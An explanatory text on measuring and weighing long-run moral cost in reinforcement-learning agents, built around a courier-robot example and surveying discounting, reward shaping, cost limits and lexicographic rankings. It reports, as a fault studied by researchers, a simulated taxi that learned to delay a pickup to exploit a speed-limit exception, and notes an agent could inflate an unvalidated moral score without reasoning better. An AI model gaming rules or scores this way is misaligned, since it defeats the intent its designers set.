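The later cost L(a) combines two effects that a designer may want to separate. An action can make wrongdoing unavoidable by removing every clean continuation. It can also leave a clean continuation open but increase the wrongdoing expected from this particular agent, either by making the agent more likely to do wrong or by making the wrong more serious if it does.

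A choice can have a lower expected moral cost than the alternative and still leave no way to avoid doing wrong. Suppose a courier robot has to choose between a shopping street and a back lane. In the shopping street it will meet a queue of people, and it can either wait for them to move or push through at a moral cost of 2. If it pushes through half the time, the expected later cost is 1. In the back lane it will have to block somebody's garage for a minute, at a moral cost of 0.5. The lane has the lower expected cost, but only in the shopping street can the robot avoid doing wrong, by waiting.

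Which of these matters more depends on whether the robot's later behaviour can improve. If the designer can teach it to wait for queues, the later penalty for the shopping street falls to zero, while no training can lower the penalty for the lane below 0.5. If the designer must accept the robot as it is, the lane is the less harmful choice. Under a strong ban based on accurate scores, the robot would almost always wait for the queue, and nearly all its later wrongdoing would happen in places where every option was wrong.

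*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) makes the distinction precise for medicine. It separates patients in a dead end, whose condition will end badly under any treatment, from patients whose next treatment risks bringing them to that point. The method gives each condition a value that depends on the best treatment available from then on. The value is exactly −1 in a dead end, and −0.2 if the best treatment still leaves a one-in-five risk of the bad outcome. A low value above −1 is a warning, but treatment could still prevent the bad outcome.

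This works only if the value is based on the best continuation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) calls a state safe if the agent can avoid dead ends from there by choosing the right actions, so that the lowest achievable long-run cost is zero. An earlier method instead estimated the cost of the agent's current behaviour, so it treated some safe states as dead ends, especially ones the agent had hardly explored, and needlessly kept the agent away from them. A designer would make the same mistake by closing the shopping street to the courier because an untrained robot pushes through queues there.

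Feasibility also limits when a monitor can step in. For each of its 1,139 recorded sequences, *PASTABench* marks the turn when the first sign of danger appears and the turn when continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A monitor has to act between the two. The courier robot reaches the second when it can no longer leave the fast road, possibly long before the crossing comes into view. If nothing looks wrong before then, even a perfect judge of the robot's present actions will have no reason to stop it in time.

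### When the small wrong is not the best choice

In the courier example, crossing the yard without permission causes less wrongdoing than taking the fast road, but waiting for permission causes less than either. The condition for a wrong order compares two actions at a time, and an agent that considered only the road and the trespass would do a wrong it could have avoided. Trespassing has the lowest long-run moral penalty only if the courier can't wait for permission or take another course that leads to less wrongdoing.

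Plato's *Republic* contains an example with the same structure. Socrates argues that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The borrower seems to have to choose between breaking an obligation and endangering people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he can return the weapon later, when the friend is no longer a threat. Waiting removes nearly all of the conflict, just as the courier's wait removes the need to trespass.

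Waiting has a moral penalty of zero because the example assumes that a late delivery lowers the task return but is not a moral wrong. If the delay would harm the patient, and this harm had a moral penalty of 2, then trespassing, with a penalty of 1, would be the least wrongful of the three options. Whether a long-run calculation favours trespassing or waiting therefore depends on whether someone has assigned a moral penalty to the harm from delay. Even with the original figures, trespassing yields 5 more points of task return than waiting, and comparing moral penalties alone cannot determine whether those points are worth a small wrong.

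An agent can also wait in order to get around a rule. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi to obey several rules, including a speed limit that did not apply when it was carrying a passenger in the evening. In a version of the task where the taxi lost nothing by waiting before the pick-up, it learned to delay collecting its passenger until evening so that it could drive fast. It never broke a rule, but Alcaraz calls this behavior norm avoidance and treats it as a fault to correct. The taxi's delay and the courier's wait for permission both have a long-run moral penalty of zero, so we cannot use that figure alone to distinguish a robot that respects a rule from one that has found a way around it.

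## Calculating the long-run moral cost of an action

The courier's long-run moral costs came from a table that showed where each course of action led. A learning agent has no such table, so it must estimate later moral costs from experience. It can use the same method it uses to estimate later rewards.

### The moral cost-value function

Long-run moral cost has the form of a Q-value, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, define the same kind of function for safety costs. With moral costs, it is

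Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ_C · E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state, s′, and γ_C is the discount factor for moral cost. As *FISAR* (2020) points out, γ_C can differ from the discount factor for reward, though many researchers use the same value for both.

The courier's long-run costs are easiest to calculate backwards from the crossing. Every option there has a moral cost of 3 and nothing follows, so Q_C is 3. One step earlier, the fast road has an immediate cost of 0, so its Q_C is γ_C × 3, which is 3 without discounting and 2.7 with γ_C = 0.9. Trespassing has a Q_C of 1 and waiting has a Q_C of 0, so the fast road is now the worst of the three options.

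Setting γ_C to 0 leaves only c(s, a), the per-action penalty, even if the agent's discount factor for reward stays high.

The robot can learn these values by the same step-by-step correction as its Q-values, starting from a guess such as 0:

Q_C(s, a) ← Q_C(s, a) + η · [c(s, a) + γ_C · Q_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a)]

The expression in brackets is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and η is the fraction of that gap each update closes. Suppose η is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the robot takes the fast road every time. On the first run, the estimate for the crossing is still 0 when the robot arrives, so the estimate for the road stays at 0. The robot then commits the wrong, and the estimate for the crossing rises to 1.5. On the second run, the road's estimate moves halfway to 1.5, reaching 0.75, and the crossing's estimate rises to 2.25. On the third run, the road's estimate reaches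 1.5, which is more than the moral cost of trespassing. Both estimates keep rising towards 3, but by the end of the third run the robot has already committed three grave wrongs.

Li and colleagues train a neural network, called the moral network, to close the same gap. They take its costs from the human labels in the Infocom games but reduce every label to 0 for a moral action or 1 for an immoral one. The network therefore estimates roughly how many wrongs lie ahead, not how serious they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, the grave wrong at the courier's crossing would count as 0.9 and trespassing as 1, so the fast road would again wrongly look better than trespassing. Neufeld, whose agents learn a separate Q-function for rule violations, also gives every violation the same punishment, but suggests that graded punishments might sometimes be more appropriate.

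### How discounting can bring back short-sightedness

If the crossing is k steps away, its moral cost of 3 counts as 3 × γ_C^k at the moment of choice. This discounted cost falls below the immediate cost of trespassing when the crossing is at least 11 steps away with γ_C = 0.9, or at least 110 steps away with γ_C = 0.99. At those distances, the robot ranks the fast road as the lesser wrong even if all its estimates are exact. The table shows the discounted cost at various distances.

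| Way of counting | 5 steps away | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ_C = 0 (per-action penalty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ_C = 0.9 | 1.77 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| γ_C = 0.99 | 2.85 | 2.45 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Undiscounted, next 50 steps only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a killing anywhere in a 100-command Infocom episode would outweigh a lie told at the start, but with a factor of 0.9, a killing near the end would hardly count.

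One justification for discounting is that the episode may end before later consequences occur. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, treat the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If the courier had a one-in-ten chance of breaking down for good at every step, a discount factor of 0.9 would be right, because the courier would probably never reach a distant crossing. This justification doesn't apply to a robot that reliably finishes its route.

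*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) recommends discounting risk at the same rate as reward, because otherwise the learning algorithm may oscillate. But the discounted risk is never higher than the undiscounted one, so it can make a state look safer than it is. The paper therefore suggests keeping both estimates for each state, so that the agent can learn from the discounted one and the designer can check the undiscounted one against the safety threshold.

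Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same shrinkage when an agent estimates its chance of reaching a goal safely. If the chance is 95% and the goal is 200 steps away, the estimate at a discount factor of 0.99 is about 13%. They argue that adjusting the discount factor cannot by itself remove this effect, and instead divide the estimate by the average amount of discounting on successful runs. They did not test a similar correction for moral cost. It might work, but it would require an estimate of when the wrongs occur.

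A discounted total also can't be used to count an agent's wrongs, because it depends on when they occur. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a rate of dangerous actions into a discounted total by dividing it by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, one dangerous action in every ten steps gives a total of 10. This assumes that the dangerous actions are evenly spread. If an agent commits 100 wrongs of cost 1 in 1,000 steps, the discounted total is 10 if they are evenly spread, 63 if they all occur in the first 100 steps, and 0.007 if they all occur in the last 100.

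Undiscounted totals avoid these distortions and work well for tasks that end, such as a single delivery, but they can grow without limit for a robot that runs indefinitely. A robot that drives over the corner of a lawn every day and one that injures someone every day would both have an infinite long-run cost, so the designer could not use the totals to tell them apart.

A fixed horizon keeps the total finite by counting only the next H steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses one to train a model that predicts the chance of staying safe for H steps. In training, it gives less weight to unsafe examples whose violation came late, on the grounds that their labels are less reliable. The drawback of a fixed horizon is that it ignores everything after step H. If the horizon is 50 steps and a crossing is 60 steps away,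 the fast road appears to have no moral cost when the robot chooses it. The crossing comes within the horizon ten steps later, when the robot may no longer be able to leave the road.

### What the agent will do next

The moral cost-value function depends on a′, the action the agent takes next, so calculating it requires an assumption about how the agent will behave. Suppose the courier can also turn back at the crossing. Turning back has a moral cost of 0, but the courier then never delivers the medicine and earns a return of 0. If the courier chooses the least wrongful actions from then on, it turns back, and the long-run moral cost of the fast road is 0. If it keeps seeking reward, it drives on for a return of 10, and the long-run moral cost is 3.

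The two assumptions lead to different targets for learning:

least wrongful continuation: target = c(s, a) + γ_C · min Q_C(s′, a′)

current policy: target = c(s, a) + γ_C · E[Q_C(s′, a′)], with a′ chosen by the agent's present policy

Li and colleagues use the next action that their agent's own policy predicts, so their moral network estimates the cost of following the current policy. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, ask instead whether any policy could avoid every later violation. As Rao and colleagues note, if the current policy stays safe from a given state, then at least one policy can stay safe from that state. Likewise, the exact cost of the least wrongful continuation is never higher than the exact cost of following the current policy.

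A designer who calculates moral cost by assuming the least wrongful continuation can go wrong by combining the result with an ordinary Q-value. The fast road would then appear to offer a return of 10 at no moral cost, which is better than any other course. No behaviour achieves this, since turning back gives a return of 0 with no moral cost, and driving on gives 10 with a moral cost of 3. To compare courses fairly, the designer has to take the return and the moral cost from the same continuation.

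Estimating the cost of the current policy avoids that mismatch, but the policy changes as the agent learns. Once the robot has learned to turn back, the old estimate of 3 is out of date, and a robot that avoids the road will not collect the experience needed to correct it. Rao and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the safety estimate faster than the values that determine the policy, so the estimate can adjust as the policy changes. Their mathematical analysis covers a small setting in which the program updates every combination of state and action, including those the agent would otherwise avoid.

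A designer can also choose the continuation and enforce it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent has a cautious fallback policy. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the total reaches the cost limit, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose the courier robot's limit is 1 and its fallback is to turn back. It is allowed to take the fast road, because taking it and then turning back has a moral cost of 0. At the crossing, driving on would raise the total to 3, so the program makes the robot turn back. The assumption that it will turn back is now true because the program enforces it. But the robot gets a return of 0, whereas waiting for permission would have earned it 4.

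Philosophers disagree about a similar question for people, namely whether to judge a choice by what someone could do afterwards or by what she will actually do.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is the simplest long-run method, because it needs no separate cost function. If the penalty is scaled to moral cost, the new reward is

r′ = r − w · c(s, a)

Here w is the cost weight, which sets how much reward one unit of moral cost cancels. For a fixed policy and a single discount factor, the new Q-value is simply the old one minus w times the long-run moral cost:

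Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − w · Q_C(s, a)

Reward shaping also determines what the agent will do next, so the return and the moral cost are calculated for the same continuation. With w = 10, driving on at the crossing is worth 10 − 30 = −20, so the robot would turn back, which is worth 0. The fast road is therefore worth 0, and the robot waits for permission instead, which is worth 4. With w = 2, driving on is worth 4, so the robot would drive on if it reached the crossing. The fast road is then worth 4, but trespassing is worth 7, so the robot trespasses.

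Hendrycks and colleagues tried reward shaping in the Infocom games by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. It was less effective than policy shaping, but this is weak evidence about the value of looking ahead, because the policy-shaping penalty was large enough to act as a ban.

Reward shaping is also used to train language models. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes an earlier method by Tennant and colleagues for agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. The reward is the game's payoff plus a weighted moral judgement of each action. The 2026 study replaces this judgement with another language model's score, from 0 to 4, for the agent's moral reasoning. The researchers had not checked these scores against human judgements, so an agent could learn to score higher without reasoning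 better.

Including a penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid the penalized action. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if it misjudges the value of an unfamiliar situation. Mixing reward and moral cost also makes the result harder to inspect, because a Q-value of −5 could mean a slow route or a fast route that ends in a moral wrong. The designer can't give moral cost its own discount factor, and changing w generally means retraining the agent.

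Some methods combine a separate cost function with changes to the reward. *Safety Modulation* (2025) learns the long-run cost, adds it to the cost the agent has already incurred, and uses the sum to adjust the reward. The adjustment needs care, because simply subtracting the long-run cost from the reward at every step would penalize the robot repeatedly for the same wrong at the crossing as it drove along the road.

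### Errors in learned costs

Grave wrongs should be rare, which makes them hard to learn about. Suppose the fast road leads to a grave wrong once in 1,000 trips. After 500 trips, there is a 61% chance that the robot has seen none, in which case an estimate that started at 0 will still be 0. Standard tests of safe reinforcement learning can include far more violations. In three of the tasks that Keswani and colleagues used, fewer than 3% of the recorded runs were free of violations, so the model had many examples of them to learn from.

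Delay makes learning even harder, because the step-by-step correction described above moves information about a wrong back only one step per run. If the crossing is 40 steps from the choice of road, the estimate for the road stays at 0 for the first 40 runs, each of which ends in a grave wrong. Agents that store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, as Li and colleagues' agent does, can need fewer runs.

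Assigning blame is harder when a judge only says whether a whole run was acceptable. *TraCeS* (2025) trains a model on such verdicts to score each step, and the product of the scores estimates the chance that the run is acceptable. If the three steps of a run score 1, 0.5 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.45, and most of the blame falls on the second step. Ideally, the courier's model would learn to give a low score to the turn onto the fast road. To do so, it must be trained on enough acceptable and unacceptable runs to distinguish that turn from the harmless steps around it.

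The learned cost can be too low even when the errors in individual estimates average to zero. Suppose two options both have a true cost of 2, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The lower of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 1.5. An agent that assumes it will take the option with the lowest estimate therefore underestimates the cost by 0.5 on average, and carries this error into its estimates for earlier actions.

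Gao and colleagues found this bias in two established algorithms. Across several simulated tasks, the algorithms' cost estimates during training were consistently lower than the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The researchers brought the error close to zero by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. Adding the same constant everywhere worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

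Underestimating a cost can do more harm than underestimating a reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that an agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly, but a cost estimate also has to be at the right level if the agent compares it with a limit. If every estimate for the courier were 2.5 too low, waiting would still rank first, but the fast road's estimated cost would be only 0.5, which is within a limit of 1. The paper's remedy is to train several cost models, average their estimates, and add a margin that grows with the differences between them. This makes the agent more cautious where the estimates differ, but it doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake.

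Keswani and colleagues measured how often such a model is wrong by running the trained agent and comparing the model's classifications with what happened. Their model classes an action as safe if it estimates that the agent can still avoid every later violation. In the three tasks where violations occurred, the model had classed 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps followed by a violation as safe. Across all five tasks, it classed 9.2% to 32.4% of safe steps as unsafe. The agents still stayed within their cost limits on every task in the main evaluation, so an agent can meet a limit on average even when its model fails to flag many dangerous steps.

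Keswani and colleagues point out that not all of these mistakes are caused by the model, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does next. If the courier robot can turn back at the crossing, a model that classifies the fast road as safe is correct. But if the robot then drives on, the test still counts this classification as an error.

A long-run total also adds up errors in the moral scores. Suppose a classifier gives every harmless action a score of 0.05. Over 100 harmless steps, the long-run cost comes to 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9, to 3.2 at 0.99, and to 5 without discounting. In the last two cases, the harmless steps together look worse than a grave wrong. A higher discount factor lets the agent take account of more distant wrongs, but it also adds up more errors. These errors all make harmless actions look worse, so they don't cancel out, and they count most against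 long routes. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the games' human labels, which would not be available for most tasks outside a game.

Learned costs can also be too low in exactly the states the agent visits. In navigation tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), one agent satisfied the limit on its learned cost while its true cost exceeded the real limit. In another case, the learned cost was high although the true cost was low, which made the agent too cautious. The paper's own method kept the learned and true costs aligned. These experiments concerned physical safety, where a simulator can supply the true cost. A designer who relies on learned moral scores may have no true cost to check them against.

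### Averages that hide disasters

Even an exact long-run cost is an average, and a low average can include rare disasters. Suppose the courier can take a back lane, where it always blocks a garage at a moral cost of 0.5, or a road, where one trip in ten ends in a grave wrong with a cost of 3. The expected cost is 0.5 for the lane and 0.3 for the road, so the courier takes the road. Rao and colleagues likewise object that methods that limit expected cost keep an agent safe only on average.

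A risk-sensitive measure gives more weight to the worst outcomes. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For the worst tenth of trips, CVaR is 0.5 for the lane and 3 for the road, so the robot takes the lane. But over ten trips, the lane produces 5 units of moral cost and the road produces 3 on average, so the robot avoids rare grave wrongs by committing more wrongdoing in total. The designer has to decide whether that is better, and the answer can change with the fraction chosen.

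The 2026 work on fixed horizons uses CVaR differently, to combine the safety predictions of several trained models, giving more weight to the more pessimistic predictions. This protects against errors in the models, but not against bad outcomes that happen by chance. If every model correctly predicted that one trip in ten would end in a grave wrong, their predictions would be identical, and combining them would still give an expected cost of 0.3.

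Keswani and colleagues replace the sum of costs over time with the cost of the worst single violation. This prevents a long series of harmless actions, each mistakenly given a small cost, from outweighing one grave wrong. But it ignores repetition, so the courier's 40 drives over the corner of a lawn would count as 0.1 instead of 4.

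## Weighing long-run moral cost against the task

The courier robot's fast road (A) has a long-run moral cost of 3 and a task return of 10. Trespassing (B) has a cost of 1 and a return of 9, and waiting for permission (C) has a cost of 0 and a return of 4. Waiting has the lowest moral cost but also the lowest return, so the designer has to decide how much task success to give up to reduce wrongdoing. The designer can subtract a weighted moral cost from the return, set a limit on moral cost, or rank minimizing it above the task. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers add ethics to the reward as another objective, while others treat it as a constraint.

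### Putting a price on moral cost

A designer who uses a cost weight, w, has the robot maximise

return − w × long-run moral cost

The fast road then scores 10 − 3w, trespassing scores 9 − w and waiting scores 4. The robot takes the fast road if w is below 0.5, trespasses if w is between 0.5 and 5, and waits if w is above 5. Reward shaping with the same weight leads to the same choices.

The weight is measured in points of reward, so the right value depends on how the designer scores the task. If the designer doubles every reward, the three returns become 20, 18 and 8, and the robot trespasses at any weight between 1 and 10. A weight of 6, which used to make the robot wait, now makes it trespass, even though nothing about the yard or its owner has changed.

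Some courses are not the best at any weight. Suppose the robot could also take a side street, where it would damage a fence, for a moral cost of 2 and a return of 9.2. The fast road scores higher than the side street at every weight below 0.8, and trespassing scores higher than the side street at every weight above 0.2, so the robot never takes the side street. Yet a designer willing to accept a moral cost of up to 2 on any delivery would choose it, since it earns more than trespassing. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) state in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that, in general, trying different weights can only find policies on the convex hull. On a plot of return against moral cost, this is the outer edge made of straight lines between the best corner points. The side street lies just inside the line from the fast road to trespassing.

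### A weight that puts morality first

A designer who never wants the robot to trade wrongdoing for speed could simply make the weight very large. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, asked whether some finite weight is always large enough. They give the agent three reward functions. R₀ measures success at the task, R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. They call a policy ethical if its long-run totals of R_N and R_E are both as high as any policy can make them, and ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task return of all ethical policies. They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight w such that every policy that maximises the expected total of

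R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal.

If nothing earns praise and R_N is minus the moral cost, the ethical policies are the least wrongful ones. A finite problem always has at least one such policy, even if every policy involves some wrong. When praise also counts, there may be no ethical policy. For example, if the only way to rescue somebody is to steal a boat, no policy has both the least wrongdoing and the most praise.

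The courier example shows why the theorem holds. A more wrongful course stops being attractive once the weight exceeds its extra return divided by its extra moral cost. Compared with waiting, the fast road earns 6 more points for 3 more units of moral cost, so any weight above 2 rules it out. Trespassing earns 5 more points for 1 more unit, so ruling it out takes a weight above 5. The weight must exceed the largest of these ratios. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies to check (random mixtures can't score higher than the best policy in the mix), so there is always a largest ratio.

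The theorem can fail if the agent has a continuous range of options. Suppose the robot could cut any distance x across the yard, gaining x points of return at a moral cost of x². If the moral cost has weight w, the best distance is 1/(2w), which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar compute the policies that are best at some weight, then look for a weight at which the ethical-optimal ones score highest in every state. Their example is a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 points at its goal and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. Throwing the rubbish at another agent scores −10 on the norm scale, and pushing it into a bin scores 10 for praise.

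| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, an ordinary learning agent did learn to put the rubbish in the bin. (The 10 points for the bin come to only 2.4, apparently because of discounting, and this raises the weight the agent needs.)

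The method needs a complete description of the environment and identifies the ethical-optimal policy before it calculates the weight, so a designer who can run it has little need to train an agent to find that policy. The theorem is more useful as an assurance that a large enough weight exists, but then the designer has to guess how large. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds that the guarantee covers an agent only once it has learned a policy close enough to the optimal one.

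Guessing a weight that is far too high also causes problems, because the weight multiplies errors in the estimated moral cost along with any real wrongs. At a weight of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in that estimate counts as much as 10 points of return, which is the most the courier could earn. The robot would then choose its route mainly based on noise in its estimates.

### Setting a limit

Instead of pricing moral cost, a designer can state how much of it is acceptable. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. It adds a cost function and a cost limit, d, to an ordinary Markov decision process, and the agent's problem becomes

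maximise E[return] subject to E[total moral cost] ≤ d

The courier has to wait for permission when the limit is 0, but it trespasses when the limit is 1 because no policy within that limit earns more.

Learning algorithms often enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. This is a cost weight that the program adjusts by itself. The agent learns from the reward r − λc, and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

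λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the average moral cost of recent runs and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty for wrongdoing rises when Ĉ is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the courier's limit is 1, η is 0.1, and the robot always finds the best course for the current multiplier. At λ = 0 it takes the fast road, whose cost is 2 units over the limit, so λ rises to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6. The robot prefers to trespass once λ exceeds 0.5, a threshold the designer didn't need to know, so it switches at 0.6. The cost now equals the limit, so λ stays at 0.6.

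With a limit of 0, the multiplier can never fall, because the moral cost can't be less than the limit. In the courier example, the multiplier rises past 5, the robot starts to wait, and the multiplier stops rising. But if some wrong is unavoidable, or a classifier gives harmless actions small positive scores, the average moral cost never reaches zero. The multiplier then rises forever unless the program caps it, as the program Singh and colleagues used does.

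With a limit of 2, the best policy is to toss a coin between the fast road and trespassing, for an average cost of 2 and an average return of 9.5. No single weight makes this policy the only best choice. At a weight of 0.5, both courses and every mixture of them score 8.5, while at any other weight one of the two courses beats the even mix. The multiplier therefore swings around 0.5. It rises when the robot takes the fast road, until the robot switches to trespassing and the multiplier falls again. The moral cost averages 2 over the whole of training, but if training stops while the robot is taking the fast road, the finished robot takes it every time, at a cost of 3.

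### On average or in every run

Even if the robot does toss a coin, half of its deliveries end in a grave wrong. The average stays within the limit of 2 only because the other half carry smaller penalties. Singh and colleagues object that good conduct in one run does not undo harm done in another, so an ethical limit should apply to each run separately. They accept limits on the average for things like electricity, where using less today makes up for using more yesterday.

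The two kinds of limit differ in when the program takes the average. Suppose a run scores its full return if its moral cost is at most 2, and nothing otherwise. If the program averages the runs first, the coin-tossing policy has a cost of 2 and scores 9.5, which is better than the 9 from always trespassing. If the program scores each run first, the fast-road runs score 0 and the trespassing runs score 9. The coin-tossing policy then averages only 4.5, so the robot should always trespass.

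An agent under a limit of this kind has to keep a record of what it has done. Whether the courier may cross a yard now depends on whether it has already crossed one on this delivery, which it can't tell from its view of the street. Singh and colleagues therefore include running totals of reward and violations in what their agent observes.

The researchers tested the idea in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food and farming is slower. An agent with no ethical training killed at least one animal in 95% of its runs and averaged a return of 37.1. They then compared agents with similar returns over about 2,400 runs each.

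| Agent | Average return | Runs with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 in every run | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit of 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed weight looks much worse than the others, partly because its weight was so low that it killed nearly twice as often overall. Comparing the two agents with limits is fairer, because they killed at almost the same rate. The per-run limit reduced the number of bad runs with no real loss of return, though bad runs were rare to begin with. The agent with this limit still killed an animal, as the limit allowed, in about half of its runs.

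In a second task, the agent could cut up to 8 units of wood per run, and each unit beyond that was a violation. The agent with the per-run limit committed more than one violation in 10% of its runs, against 55% for the closest agent with a limit on the average. The gap is much larger here, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers trained each version only three times, and one of the training runs in this task collapsed. They also haven't yet compared their method with Sauté RL, an earlier technique that also shows the agent how much of its budget is left.

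A per-run limit depends on what the designer counts as a run. If the courier makes 20 deliveries a day, a limit of one trespass per delivery allows 20 trespasses a day, while a limit of one per working day allows one.

### Ranking moral cost above the task

Under a strict ranking, the robot compares long-run moral costs first and uses the return only to break ties. The courier therefore waits for permission, no matter how high the return from the other courses would be. Neufeld describes how an agent can apply this ranking at each step by keeping only the actions with the lowest estimated long-run moral cost in the current state, then taking the one with the highest Q-value.

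Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are least wrongful, because multiplying every moral cost by the same positive number leaves the policies in the same order.

Exact ties are rare in practice, though. A learning agent might estimate the long-run moral cost of two harmless routes at 0.030 and 0.031. Under a strict ranking, it takes the first route even if the second is twice as fast, so estimation errors determine its choice and task performance has no effect.

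Thresholded lexicographic ordering is a common way to loosen the ranking. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024), the designer lists the objectives in order of importance and gives each one except the last a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't count. If the courier's moral threshold is a cost of 1, trespassing and waiting are both good enough, and the robot trespasses because that earns more. Some versions instead use a slack, which is how much worse than the best available result an outcome may be. A threshold might require a journey to take at most 30 minutes, whereas a slack might allow it to take up to 20% longer than the fastest route.

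Training an agent to follow such an ordering is hard. The standard method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, learns a value for each objective and uses the thresholds to filter the actions. Ordinary Q-learning works because the best way to continue depends only on the current state. With thresholds, it can also depend on what the agent has already done, so the usual equation for the best action's value and the proof that learning will settle on the right answer no longer hold.

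The method is known to fail when costs arise along the way and not just at the end, as moral costs usually do. Suppose the courier has a threshold of 1, has already crossed one yard, and comes to another. The algorithm counts only future costs, and crossing again would add 1, which is within the threshold. The courier therefore crosses, bringing its total to 2. A strict ranking avoids this fault because adding the same past cost to every option doesn't change which option is lowest. Slacks have a similar weakness if the courier may use them at every step. If it can exceed the lowest possible cost by 1 at each of ten choices, it can exceed it by 10 in total.

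Tercan and Prabhu found that another failure occurs when the most important objective is to reach a goal. Suppose a courier robot's first duty is to deliver the medicine and its second is to avoid disturbing people on the way. With discounting, the value of delivering reaches its threshold only at the last step, so the robot ignores its second duty until then. Without discounting, every action that leaves delivery possible has the full value, so the robot can put off the delivery indefinitely while its first duty still counts as satisfied.

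Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. At each update, the program works on the most important objective that is still short of its threshold, and changes the policy only in directions that should not worsen any objective ranked above it. In two small mazes where the older method fails, 7 of 10 training attempts in one and 4 of 10 in the other produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. The mazes are therefore solvable, but the new method still failed in most attempts on one of them, so it is not ready for a delivery robot.

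### What each method asks of the designer

Changing the details of a task affects each method differently. The table shows which course the courier takes under a weight of 6, a limit of 1 in every run, and a strict ranking.

| Version of the example | Weight of 6 | Limit of 1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wait | Trespass | Wait |
| All returns doubled | Trespass | Trespass | Wait |
| All moral costs doubled | Wait | Wait | Wait |
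| Trespassing returns only 4.1 | Wait | Trespass | Wait |
| Trespassing has a moral cost of only 0.01 | Trespass | Trespass | Wait |

To choose a weight, the designer has to decide how much task success offsets a given amount of wrongdoing, and revise the weight whenever the scoring of the task changes. A limit doesn't depend on the scale of the task score, but it puts no penalty on wrongdoing below the limit, so in the fourth row the robot trespasses to gain a tenth of a point. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues also add a small penalty for each violation within the limit. This again requires a weight, but a less important one.

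The right limit isn't obvious either, since a looser one can allow more killing without improving the return. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of killings allowed per run from 1 to 2 and then to 4, the average return did not rise (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), while the average number of killings in the worst tenth of runs doubled.

A ranking requires the fewest numbers and gives the most extreme results. In the last row, the robot gives up 5 of its 9 points to avoid a moral cost of 0.01. That may be right if the 0.01 represents a real wrong, however small, but it is absurd if it is a classifier's error.

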